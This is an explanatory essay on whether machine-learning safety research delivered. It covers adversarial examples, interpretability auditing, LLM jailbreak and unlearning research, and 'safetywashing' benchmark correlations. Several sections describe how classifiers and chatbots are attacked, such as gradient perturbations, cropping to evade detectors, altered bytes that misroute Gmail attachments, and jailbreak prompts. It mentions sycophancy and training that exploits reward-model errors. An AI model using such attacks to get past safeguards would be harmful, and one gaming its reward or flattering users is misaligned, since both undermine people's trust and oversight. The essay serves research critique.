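# Which Research Programs Once Claimed as Safety-Relevant Delivered, and Why Others Did Not

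## What it means for safety research to deliver

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through attacks, careless use or the systems' own errors. Much of it belongs to machine learning, the branch of computing in which engineers write procedures that learn rules from examples. Since about 2013, machine learning researchers have worked on several safety problems in turn, including images altered to fool a classifier, the opacity of large networks, and the difficulty of specifying to a machine what people want. Part of the case for this work was that it would make AI safer. Researchers disagree about how much it did, and about why some of it worked and some did not.

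### The systems under study

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Given an image, the first layer multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces the output. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training usually starts with random weights, and a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training program uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each weight, which shows whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Repeating this over many examples is called gradient descent. It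 gives engineers a working network but doesn't explain how the network works.

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It computes a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score. A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Chatbots are language models with further training.

An attacker can use the same slopes to make a network fail. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the slope of the loss for each pixel, and shifts the pixels so that the loss rises. The result is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, though the network labels only one of them "panda". The distance ‖x −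 x̃‖ between the original picture x and the altered picture x̃ is tiny, but the network's answer changes.

To study a network's internal activity, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from that activity. They record the numbers that a layer produces for many examples, label each example, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts the label. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without changing the network. In an image classifier called ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels got 99 percent of the images wrong, while a probe on the last block of layers got 31 percent wrong. For a language model, the property might be the number of lines in a piece of code, as in *LPASS* (2025). A successful probe shows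 that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it.

### Programs and their theories of impact

A research program is a body of work by many people that shares a problem, methods and a stated purpose. Its theory of impact is the chain of claims explaining how its results would lead to less harm from AI. Stanford's *Unlocking Research Potential* recommends that scholars build this chain by listing everything that would have to happen or be true for the intended outcome to follow.

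Interpretability, the research that explains a model's behavior from its internal workings, has an unusually full record of such theories. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected 19 of them. One is auditing: after training a model, its developer checks it for dangerous aims and releases it only if the check comes out clean. Written out, the theory runs roughly like this:

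1. A model with dangerous aims differs internally from a safe one, in a way that some tool could register.
2. Researchers can build that tool, and it works on the largest models with few misses.
3. The tool exposes models that would pass ordinary tests of behavior.
4. Developers run it before release and hold back any model that fails.
5. Holding the model back prevents harm, because nobody else soon releases one just as dangerous.

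Any of these five claims can fail while the rest hold. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), an exercise for interpretability researchers, helps identify the weak points. A crude tool is good enough to find a dangerous ability, but a clean result means little unless the search was extremely thorough. There are also rival methods, and the exercise mentions one for manipulation, which is deliberately training the model to manipulate people and measuring how good it gets, without examining its internals. No laboratory result can settle what developers and their competitors do. If each of the five claims has an 80 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

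A small discussion group that Nanda ran rated auditing third of the 19 theories of impact, and it was the most controversial of the highly rated entries. In a later comment on the list, Nanda preferred keeping many theories in mind to reasoning backward from "a specific and fragile theory of change". That seems reasonable advice for someone choosing a project, but it makes the results harder to judge, because with 19 theories almost any good outcome will count as promised. It is fairer to hold a program to the purpose that its central papers stated when they appeared, and to treat any benefit they did not name as a by-product.

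### The waves since 2013

Dating the study of attacks on machine learning to 2013 is partly a convention. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) traced it to work on spam filters in 2004 and complained that newcomers got the date wrong. Spammers were already getting past filters then by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2013, researchers discovered that deep networks, which have many layers, had the same weakness.

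- 2013, norm-bounded robustness, meaning the right answer for every change to an input that is smaller than a fixed size: Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples", and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to make them and trained networks on them.
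- 2013, saliency maps and feature visualization: *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a method for marking the parts of an image that most affect a classification, and another for generating an image typical of a category.
- 2017, training on human feedback: Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of short video clips and trained software agents toward the behavior that a learned model of those preferences scored highly.
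- 2017, certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated bound alters the answer: *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) appeared in November, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, followed in January.
- 2023, sparse autoencoders: researchers began training these networks to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to name. Early in 2025 Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took stock of the wider field.
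- 2026: theorists are still at work on small adversarial changes to images, thirteen years after the first paper.

The 2013 result was surprising because networks handle ordinary noise well. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, the network still classified about half correctly. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, chosen to raise the network's error, made it misclassify every digit. The researchers described these failures as "intrinsic blind spots" in what networks learn. They also found that random combinations of a network's internal units were as meaningful as single units. If so, researchers who inspect units one at a time will miss much of what the network represents. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to address this problem.

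The early papers vary considerably in how openly they claimed a safety purpose. Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a step toward answering concerns about misaligned systems, whose objectives differ from what people want. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that training on adversarial examples improved a network's ordinary accuracy, lowering its error on a standard test set of digits.

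### Tests of delivery

A program can "work" in several senses, and much disagreement about the record comes from confusing them. Five questions distinguish these senses.

- Did the program solve the problem it stated? Here the standard is the program's own. Raghunathan and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every attack within a bound, and they got one for a small network: no attack that shifts each pixel by at most 0.1 can push its error on digits above 35 percent.
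- Do real systems use the result? Products and companies' routine procedures count. Citations and follow-up papers do not.
- Did anyone measure a reduction in harm, or in a good proxy for it? Nobody can yet count the harm from future AI, so proxies often have to do. The share of real attacks that get past a working filter is a good one. A benchmark score is a poor one unless there is evidence that it moves with the harm.
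- Would it have happened anyway?
- Were there by-products?

A program fully delivers when it solves its problem, the solution is used in real systems, and harm is lower than it would have been without the program. A program also deserves credit for its by-products, but they do not show that its theory of impact was right.

Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to spot photographs of counterfeit watches. Researchers worry that sellers will alter pixels to fool it, and after some years they produce a classifier that no small alteration can fool. The marketplace installs it, but complaints about fake watches stay at 400 a month because sellers photograph genuine watches, leave the pixels unaltered, and mail buyers fakes. The research program solved its stated problem and a real system uses the result, yet harm did not fall. If the new classifier also turns out to be good at finding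 stolen photographs, that is a by-product.

Adoption on its own is weak evidence of benefit, as real cases in medicine show. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites the preventive use of the drug lidocaine in heart attack patients, which was widespread for 25 years without evidence that it was effective.

The hardest of the five questions is whether the work would have happened anyway. Nobody can rerun history, but the papers sometimes contain clues. Christiano and colleagues listed much earlier work on learning from human ratings, and described their contribution as scaling it up to deep networks and far more complex behavior. Raghunathan and colleagues credited Kolter and Wong with concurrent work on trainable, certifiable defenses. When two groups reach similar results within a few months of each other, either paper alone probably made little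 difference, though the research program they both belong to may still have made a large one.

### Two traps in looking back

Tracing a celebrated success back to the research behind it cannot show how often research of that sort succeeds, because the failures never enter the sample. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) is a model of how to avoid this problem. It followed 101 articles, published in six major journals between 1979 and 1983, that each clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 had led to a randomized trial, 19 to a trial with favorable results and five to a licensed use. Only one was in wide use. A historian who started from that one would have found a promising laboratory paper behind it, and might have wrongly concluded that such papers usually lead to widely used treatments. Studying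 only notorious failures biases the sample in the other direction.

In 2016, a group of researchers published a set of problems that is close to a dated list of promises for AI safety. The timeline above is not such a list. It covers waves that people remember because they were large, so it can show how programs succeed or fail but not how often.

The other mistake is to call a program a failure too early. Two American studies of the 1960s reached nearly opposite verdicts on basic research, partly because they covered different lengths of time. Project Hindsight, a Defense Department study of weapon systems, looked back 20 years and classed only 0.3 percent of the contributing research events as undirected science. TRACES, which the National Science Foundation commissioned in reply, had no such limit. Its researchers traced magnetic ferrites, a material used in early computer memories, back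 to crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70 percent of the events they traced were research with no application in view, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), and these peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The difference in time span does not fully explain the opposite verdicts. Hindsight covered military systems and TRACES civilian ones, the TRACES teams had wide discretion in classifying events, and the sponsors had different institutional goals, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine also notes.

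There is no standard time to wait before judging whether research has delivered. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on the delay between medical research and practice and found that few were comparable. Three estimates agreed on the often repeated figure of 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process. How long to wait also depends on the kind of research. In RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011), Steven Wooding, who led the study, judged clinical research more effective for helping patients within 15 to 20 years and basic research better for building knowledge over the longer term.

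Still, a program can't be counted as "not yet delivered" forever. Among the 101 medical promises, those without a published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. Software has no equivalent of a drug trial to slow it down, so the wait should, if anything, be shorter. Research on robustness to small image changes has therefore had enough time for us to judge it fairly firmly, but any judgment of sparse autoencoders has to be provisional because that work is only about three years old.

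People explain the record in four main ways. Some say much of the research addressed the wrong problems, ones that seldom arise in real attacks or failures. Others say researchers counted gains in general capability as gains in safety. Defenders of the research answer that its benefits often came later, and in forms missing from its theories of impact. Other defenders point to its practical use, and give the most credit to work that helps with a concrete problem in a real system.

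## The case that the research addressed the wrong problems

Some of the research may have disappointed because researchers defended against attacks that nobody had much reason to carry out. If so, they chose the wrong problem, and even a perfect solution would have protected very little. Critics direct this argument mainly at work on norm-bounded robustness.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the case most fully in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, and one of them was Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had given the field its standard measure of success. They argued that papers on defenses had mostly considered "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They exempted some work on spam filters and malware detectors that started from realistic attacks, as well as studies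 of small changes to inputs that made no claim about security.

### The standard game and its rules

Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an input x, drawn at random from the data, with correct label y. The attacker may add any change δ whose size ‖δ‖ is within a fixed limit ε, and wins if the classifier mislabels x + δ. Researchers usually search within this limit for the δ that maximizes the loss L(x + δ, y), then report how often the classifier still gets the label right.

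Defense papers often justified the limit on ‖δ‖ by saying that an attacker must go unnoticed, but ‖δ‖ is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a white digit on a black background one pixel to the left turns some pixels along its edges from black to white, which is the largest change a pixel can undergo. The limit therefore forbids this shift, even though hardly anyone would see the difference.

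Many attackers also don't care whether anyone notices. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from a given input and may alter it only in ways that no person could detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face this limit and found no compelling example.
- Content-preserving change: the attacker starts from a given input and may alter it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone trying to get a compromising picture of a particular person past a social network's filter needs the picture to go on showing that person.
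- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may make any input that looks ordinary to a human. A banned visitor may wear any disguise that fools the face recognition cameras, provided the guards see what looks like a normal face.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may make any input that carries a certain payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face.

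The paper's example of a content-preserving attack is an illegal pay-per-view stream. A pirate rebroadcasts a boxing match to people who haven't paid, and the platform runs a classifier that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. Suppose the platform installs a perfect norm-bounded defense, so that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel, about 3 percent of the range from black to white, can fool the classifier. The pirate crops the picture slightly and adds a wide border. Many pixels now differ from the original by far more than the limit, so the defense doesn't cover the change. Viewers can see the border, but they put up with it because they want to watch the fight. The pirate doesn't need to hide the changes from anyone, so a defense that covers only changes too small to notice doesn't stop him. Gilmer and colleagues noted that real pirates already crop videos or film a television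 screen.

The examples that defense papers used to motivate the standard rules were no more convincing. One was a subtly altered stop sign that makes self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

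Some defenses could make a system easier to attack, because they raised its error rate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who is free to choose inputs can submit unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong. This takes 20 tries on average at an error rate of 5 percent, but only eight if a defense raises the rate to 12.5 percent.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defense at the time for handwritten digit recognition, which nobody had broken within the limit on image changes it was designed for. They altered only the background pixels, so that every digit stayed readable, and the defense failed on every picture. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to succeed and no knowledge of the model. This experiment is the paper's best evidence because it directly tests whether a defense that succeeds under the standard rules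 also succeeds under looser ones. However, recognizing handwritten digits is a long way from any real product.

In the paper itself, Goodfellow disagreed with part of the argument. He wrote that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A defense that somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs may be worth having if attacks are common enough. One defended model in the paper was worth using only if an attacker of the specified kind was present more than 7.1 percent of the time. An operator could try to estimate that share for a real system, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure one.

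### How real attackers behave

Later studies of practice mostly support the critics. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) pointed to abundant evidence that attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and said that security practitioners had therefore not made these defenses a priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why gradient-based attacks are difficult in network intrusion detection. Outsiders cannot see a deployed model's loss gradients or query the system. Its measurements of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely.

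*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published attacks described as "real-world" and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that it was unclear who would want to do the same maliciously. Still, a company whose classifier fails may never learn how an attacker caused the failure, so malicious attacks may be less rare than the few known cases suggest.

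### Errors that remain after training

Alex Ray, who works on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend (AI alignment), made the complaint more harshly in a collection of short notes, *Giving Newcomb's Problem to Infosec Nerds*. Ray recalled rooms full of research posters on variations of norm-bounded attacks and training. Nearly all of the posters included a claim to help with safety, alignment or something similar, and Ray thought nearly all of those claims were wrong.

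Ray's main objection to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it err, was that a team can train only against the failures it has found. If a model has 100 kinds of failure and the team can detect 60, successful training removes those 60 but leaves the other 40, and the team no longer has failed tests to warn it of them. Ray also suspected that training might add new failures while removing old ones, but accepted that a strong enough adversary and a wide enough range of inputs could eventually produce a robust model.

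Ray made a further argument about language models, using a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, as the example. If a developer wants to ban the idea of violent harm to a person, training can penalize a sentence in which someone is cut with a knife, but the model still has to write about cooking with knives. A model that can combine ideas can then rebuild the banned idea from permitted parts.

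The objection matters less if training against known failures also removes unknown ones, and the evidence on that is mixed. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the best solutions to the norm-bounded problem did not seem to generalize to other threat models, meaning other assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), however, found that improving a classifier's adversarial robustness also improved its robustness to corrupted images. So the training removes some errors it wasn't aimed at, but corruption such as random noise, unlike an attacker, doesn't search for a model's weak points.

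### Carlini's warning

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defenses, drew a lesson for alignment researchers in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He granted that his field's standard demonstration, a picture of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole", threatens no one. But he thought it pointed to a fundamental problem with machine learning models, which is that people can easily make them fail. It worried him that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do.

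They had failed despite an unusual advantage. The gradients that help an attacker also make a defense easy to test, and no such shortcut exists for finding flaws in ordinary software. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defense of an image classifier worked. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he compared the field unfavorably with cryptography, where researchers took less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect".

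Carlini advised against working on any problem that nobody could solve without also solving the adversarial example problem. Making a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb, however the user words the request, looks like such a problem, because the user can search all possible wordings for one that works. It is also harder to study, because no formula determines whether a text gives bomb-making instructions. A questioner suggested that text might be easier to defend than images because it gives an attacker fewer possibilities. Carlini agreed that it might, but doubted that anyone could tell whether a defense had worked.

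Gilmer and colleagues thought the original problem's rules were too strict about what the attacker could submit. Carlini suspected that the rules were too generous, since they gave the attacker complete access to the model and control of every pixel. Both criticisms could be right, because the rules may have underestimated how much real attackers can change and overestimated how much those attackers know about the model.

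Carlini also gave a reason to study attacks even where no attacker exists. If a determined adversary can't make a model deceive its user, the model is very unlikely to do so by chance. But a model that fails against an adversary may still tolerate a lot of random noise, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

The advice is also hard to follow. In training on human feedback, if the learned model of people's preferences wrongly gives some bad outputs high scores, training will tend to find those outputs, because it searches for high scores. The effect is much like an attack on the preference model, although nobody intends any harm. Researchers who use one network to judge another may therefore face the adversarial example problem even if they did not choose to work on it.

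### Vaguer problems with language models

By 2026 most of this research had moved on to large language models (LLMs). Carlini and three colleagues argued in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. With images, attackers could change the input only within a numerical limit, and an attack succeeded if it produced a wrong label. With language models, researchers usually allow any input, and an attack succeeds if it produces a "harmful" answer, which people judge differently. Skilled humans still find better attacks than automatic searches do, so defenders can't generate the worst cases automatically and test against them. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and that model can itself be wrong or open to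 attack.

One of the paper's case studies is machine unlearning, the removal of something a model has learned. The original problem was precise: produce a model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a given example x. Retraining from scratch without x meets this definition, and researchers have found other exact solutions.

With language models, the aim became to remove knowledge of a whole topic, such as how to make biological weapons. The definition no longer fit, because no single example contains a whole topic. A model might learn the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles without training on the book. Developers also want to keep the model's knowledge of virology, and no sharp line separates that from what they want to remove. Researchers can seldom afford to train a second model without the topic for comparison. They also commonly assume an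 attacker who can retrain the model, which makes a defense much harder to build. Finally, a model may still contain information that it doesn't produce when asked, so passing such a test is weak evidence that the information is gone.

Rando and colleagues accepted the common reply that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but saw hardly any improvement against the strongest attacks. Stopping most casual misuse still reduces harm, even if an expert can get through. Average resistance matters much less for a danger that a single successful attack could bring about, such as help with a biological weapon. The paper's title therefore fits security against the most capable attackers better than it fits safety in general.

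### Was it a necessary first step?

Defenders of the early research have a good answer to Gilmer and colleagues, which is that norm-bounded robustness was necessary for security, even though everyone knew it was not sufficient. Rando and colleagues list this answer among the views opposed to their own, but they too describe the norm bound as a meaningful necessary condition.

Small changes usually preserve an image's content, so a classifier that withstands all content-preserving changes must withstand those small changes too. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the norm-bounded game as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and they hoped its solution would generalize.

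But meeting one necessary condition doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. A secure house needs a lock on the front door, but the lock won't stop a burglar who finds a window open. In the digits experiment, a defense that nobody had broken against small changes gave no protection against changes to the background. Robustness to small changes is also necessary only for withstanding every possible attack, and a spam filter can be useful without it. Gilmer and colleagues praised earlier work on a filter that resisted spammers' deliberate misspellings, although the filter would still fail in the worst case.

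The reply is more convincing as a defense of the research's scientific value. Rando and colleagues still recommend formal, well-defined problems for understanding adversarial machine learning, and they cite norm-bounded changes as a good example. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, likewise want narrower problems for language models. They blame the poor record on weak evaluation more than on the choice of problem, since later tests exposed most of the proposed defenses as flawed. Even Gilmer and colleagues left room for work on small changes. They asked researchers either to adopt a realistic threat model or to give a different reason for the work, probably one other than security. The remaining objection is that work on the narrow problem could not by itself support the promise of security.

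### Evidence that would count against the view

The view would be hard to defend if small, calculated changes were often attackers' easiest option, or if robustness to small changes reliably predicted robustness to the larger ones attackers use. It would also be weaker if the situations researchers assume turned out to be common in industry.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, tested that last point by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. They compared real systems with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. All six were possible in some real systems, which counts against the claim that the research had no connection with practice. But researchers often assumed that attackers had too much access, such as more queries to the model than companies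 would normally allow. The survey measured who has access to models and data, so it can show that an attack is possible but not that anyone would prefer it.

The best counterexample so far comes from Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) studied a model that identifies the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model, so an attacker could compute gradients using the same weights that Gmail used. When the researchers changed a few bytes of a malicious file, the model misidentified its type and Gmail sent it to the wrong scanner. For this system, fooling the model was easier than disguising the malware from a specialized scanner. Google then deployed a more robust version of the model.

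The attackers in the Gmail case were researchers with Google's permission, and they wrote that real adversaries had very rarely used such methods to harm a production system. They also conceded that the number of altered bytes is not a natural limit, since a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malicious if it works. The case is good evidence that calculated attacks can matter to a real product, but it does little to justify the limit on the size of changes that defined norm-bounded robustness.

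## The case that gains in capability were counted as gains in safety

Larger language models usually have broader knowledge, better reasoning and higher scores on most tests. Some of those tests are labeled with terms such as "truthfulness" or "ethics", so a company can report progress on safety even if all it did was build a larger model. Critics call this safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

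In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how easily gains in capability could be counted as gains in safety. They tested dozens of models on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and found that scores on around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who had the idea for the paper, had earlier helped create ETHICS and ImageNet-A, two of the benchmarks most strongly correlated with general ability.

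This complaint, unlike the one about unrealistic attacks, can apply to research on real safety problems. If a problem shrinks by itself as models improve, research on it can add little, because the benefit would have happened anyway.

### How to compare safety with ability

The method has four steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 ability benchmarks, such as grade-school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
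2. Turn each row into a single ability score by taking a weighted sum. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. This weighted sum is the first principal component. If B is the table and PC₁ the list of weights, model i has the ability score (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always means safer.
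4. Rank the models by ability and by safety, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

With two ability benchmarks that tend to rise together, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one unit above average on both would score 1.41, and a model one unit above on one and one unit below on the other would score 0. With the actual 12 benchmarks, this score captured 70.8 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. Among 27 base models, which have not yet been trained further into chatbots, it captured 78.3 percent and followed the amount of computation used to train them almost exactly.

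For the last step Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose five invented models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. For n models the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give something near 0.

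Ren and colleagues called the result the capabilities correlation and wrote it as a percentage, so 0.8 becomes 80 percent. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. As an example of a high correlation, they cited the 81.5 percent between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The 12 ability benchmarks had correlations of 61.5 to 89.7 percent with the ability score, partly because the score was calculated from them.

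### What the numbers were in 2024

These are some of the results for chat models and image classifiers. For the two image benchmarks, the measure of ability was ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

| Benchmark | What a safe model should do | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classify unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
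| ETHICS | Recognize right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, with the facts supplied | Answer questions about people without stereotyping | 76.8% |
| BBQ, with the facts left out | Say that the answer is unknown | −37.3% |
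| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Classify photographs correctly despite tiny calculated changes | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating whatever answer the user favors | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lack knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The high figures are easy to understand. People prefer capable assistants, so a more capable model does well on MT-Bench whether or not it is safer. A model that knows more facts repeats fewer misconceptions. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize wrongdoing, which is a kind of knowledge, and a model with that knowledge can still behave badly.

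GPQA belongs less clearly on the list. It was designed to provide difficult questions for experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, and a high score was not offered as proof of safety. Counting it as a safety benchmark makes the overall share of "around half" look somewhat worse than it is. The figure still matters for anyone who judges supervision methods by how much they raise GPQA scores, since a more capable model would also score higher.

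The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. With WMDP this is almost true by definition, because a model that can answer more questions about biology can also answer more about dangerous biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 can't produce a weapon design. So greater capability doesn't make AI safer overall, even if it raises scores on half the safety benchmarks.

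### Calibration, or how one formula can mislead

The paper's clearest example is calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 70 percent of them.

Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower is better. If c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, a simple version of the score splits into two parts:

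Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

Only the first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

A weak model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90 percent of the time but always claims to be certain is overconfident. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, with the 0.01 coming from miscalibration. Someone who used the Brier score to measure calibration would wrongly conclude that the stronger model is better calibrated.

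Root mean square calibration error avoids this by taking the square root of the first part alone. The weak model then gets 0 and the overconfident one 0.1, which ranks them correctly. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, and calibration error 20.1 percent. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5 and 15.2 percent. But on a test of everyday physical reasoning, calibration error had a 47.9 percent correlation with accuracy, above the paper's own limit for "low".

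The Brier score remains a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, since accuracy then changes little, but it is misleading for comparing a new model with an old one.

### An awkward result for the critics of small image changes

Gilmer and his co-authors had criticized research on tiny calculated changes to images and asked for tests closer to what attackers do. ImageNet-A looks closer to that because it uses natural photographs. Its scores had a 97.9 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy, however, so it measured almost nothing else. Robustness to tiny calculated changes was negatively correlated with ordinary accuracy. If researchers should choose problems that general progress won't solve, robustness to these changes was a better choice than its critics allowed.

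The −41.8 percent figure is weak evidence about what happens when developers simply build larger networks. Ren and colleagues calculated it from more than 60 image classifiers, almost all of them adversarially trained, and more than 50 of these were versions of four networks trained against changes of different sizes. Training against larger changes tends to make a network more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, which could produce a negative correlation by itself.

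It also doesn't answer the main criticism, that attackers may have no reason to exploit a weakness even if it persists through every gain in ability.

### How safetywashing happens

Ren and colleagues described three ways in which it comes about, and only some of them involve an intention to mislead.

- Association: people assume that work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety research. Some of it, they wrote, is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary capability research.
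- Public relations: companies under pressure from the public or regulators report whichever safety scores rose along with ability.
- Grant applications: researchers describe capability work as safety work because a funder wants to pay for safety.

The paper has little direct evidence of how common any of these is. High correlations show that safetywashing would be easy, not that researchers or companies did it often. The paper's best example is the version of BBQ that supplies the facts. BBQ includes that version for comparison with the ambiguous one, and it largely tests reading comprehension, but Google listed it among the safety results for its Gemma models.

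### What a correlation cannot show

A correlation across many models doesn't show that a safety method fails on any one of them. If a team applies a new training method to a single model and raises its TruthfulQA score from 50 to 60 while its ability scores stay the same, ability can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that people would keep to such comparisons. Early researchers on corrupted images, for instance, used scores that corrected for ordinary accuracy, but later researchers gradually returned to uncorrected scores. Ren and colleagues' argument therefore counts more heavily against announcements about new models than against controlled experiments.

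In a comment on the companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), shash42 raised a deeper problem. More capable models usually come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on. If a safety method worked so well that every developer adopted it, safety scores would rise along with capability, and the correlation would be high because the research had succeeded. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation, and said that an ideal training method would make every safety property improve with capability.

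The base models help separate the two explanations because they haven't had the later training in which developers do much of their safety work. Among these models, the correlation was still 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA and 64.2 percent for MT-Bench, so ability probably explains much of those results. But for BBQ with the facts left out, the correlation was 30.8 percent among base models and −37.3 percent among chat models. For resistance to human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules, it was −79.2 percent among base models and −31.4 percent among chat models. These figures depend on how developers trained the models as well as on the questions in the benchmark.

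Rank correlations also ignore the size of differences. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a company can't advertise much of an improvement if all models score nearly the same, even if their scores rise in order of ability. For the same reason, a high correlation doesn't mean that a problem is going away. If five models score 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 out of 100 for safety, in order of ability, the correlation is perfect even though all five are unsafe.

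Ren and colleagues concluded from their results that safety researchers should leave problems that improve with scale to capability researchers and concentrate on the rest. This advice makes sense if the improvement is large enough and comes before the harm does. But people already rely on today's models, and a better model in two years will not protect a hospital from the false answers it gets now.

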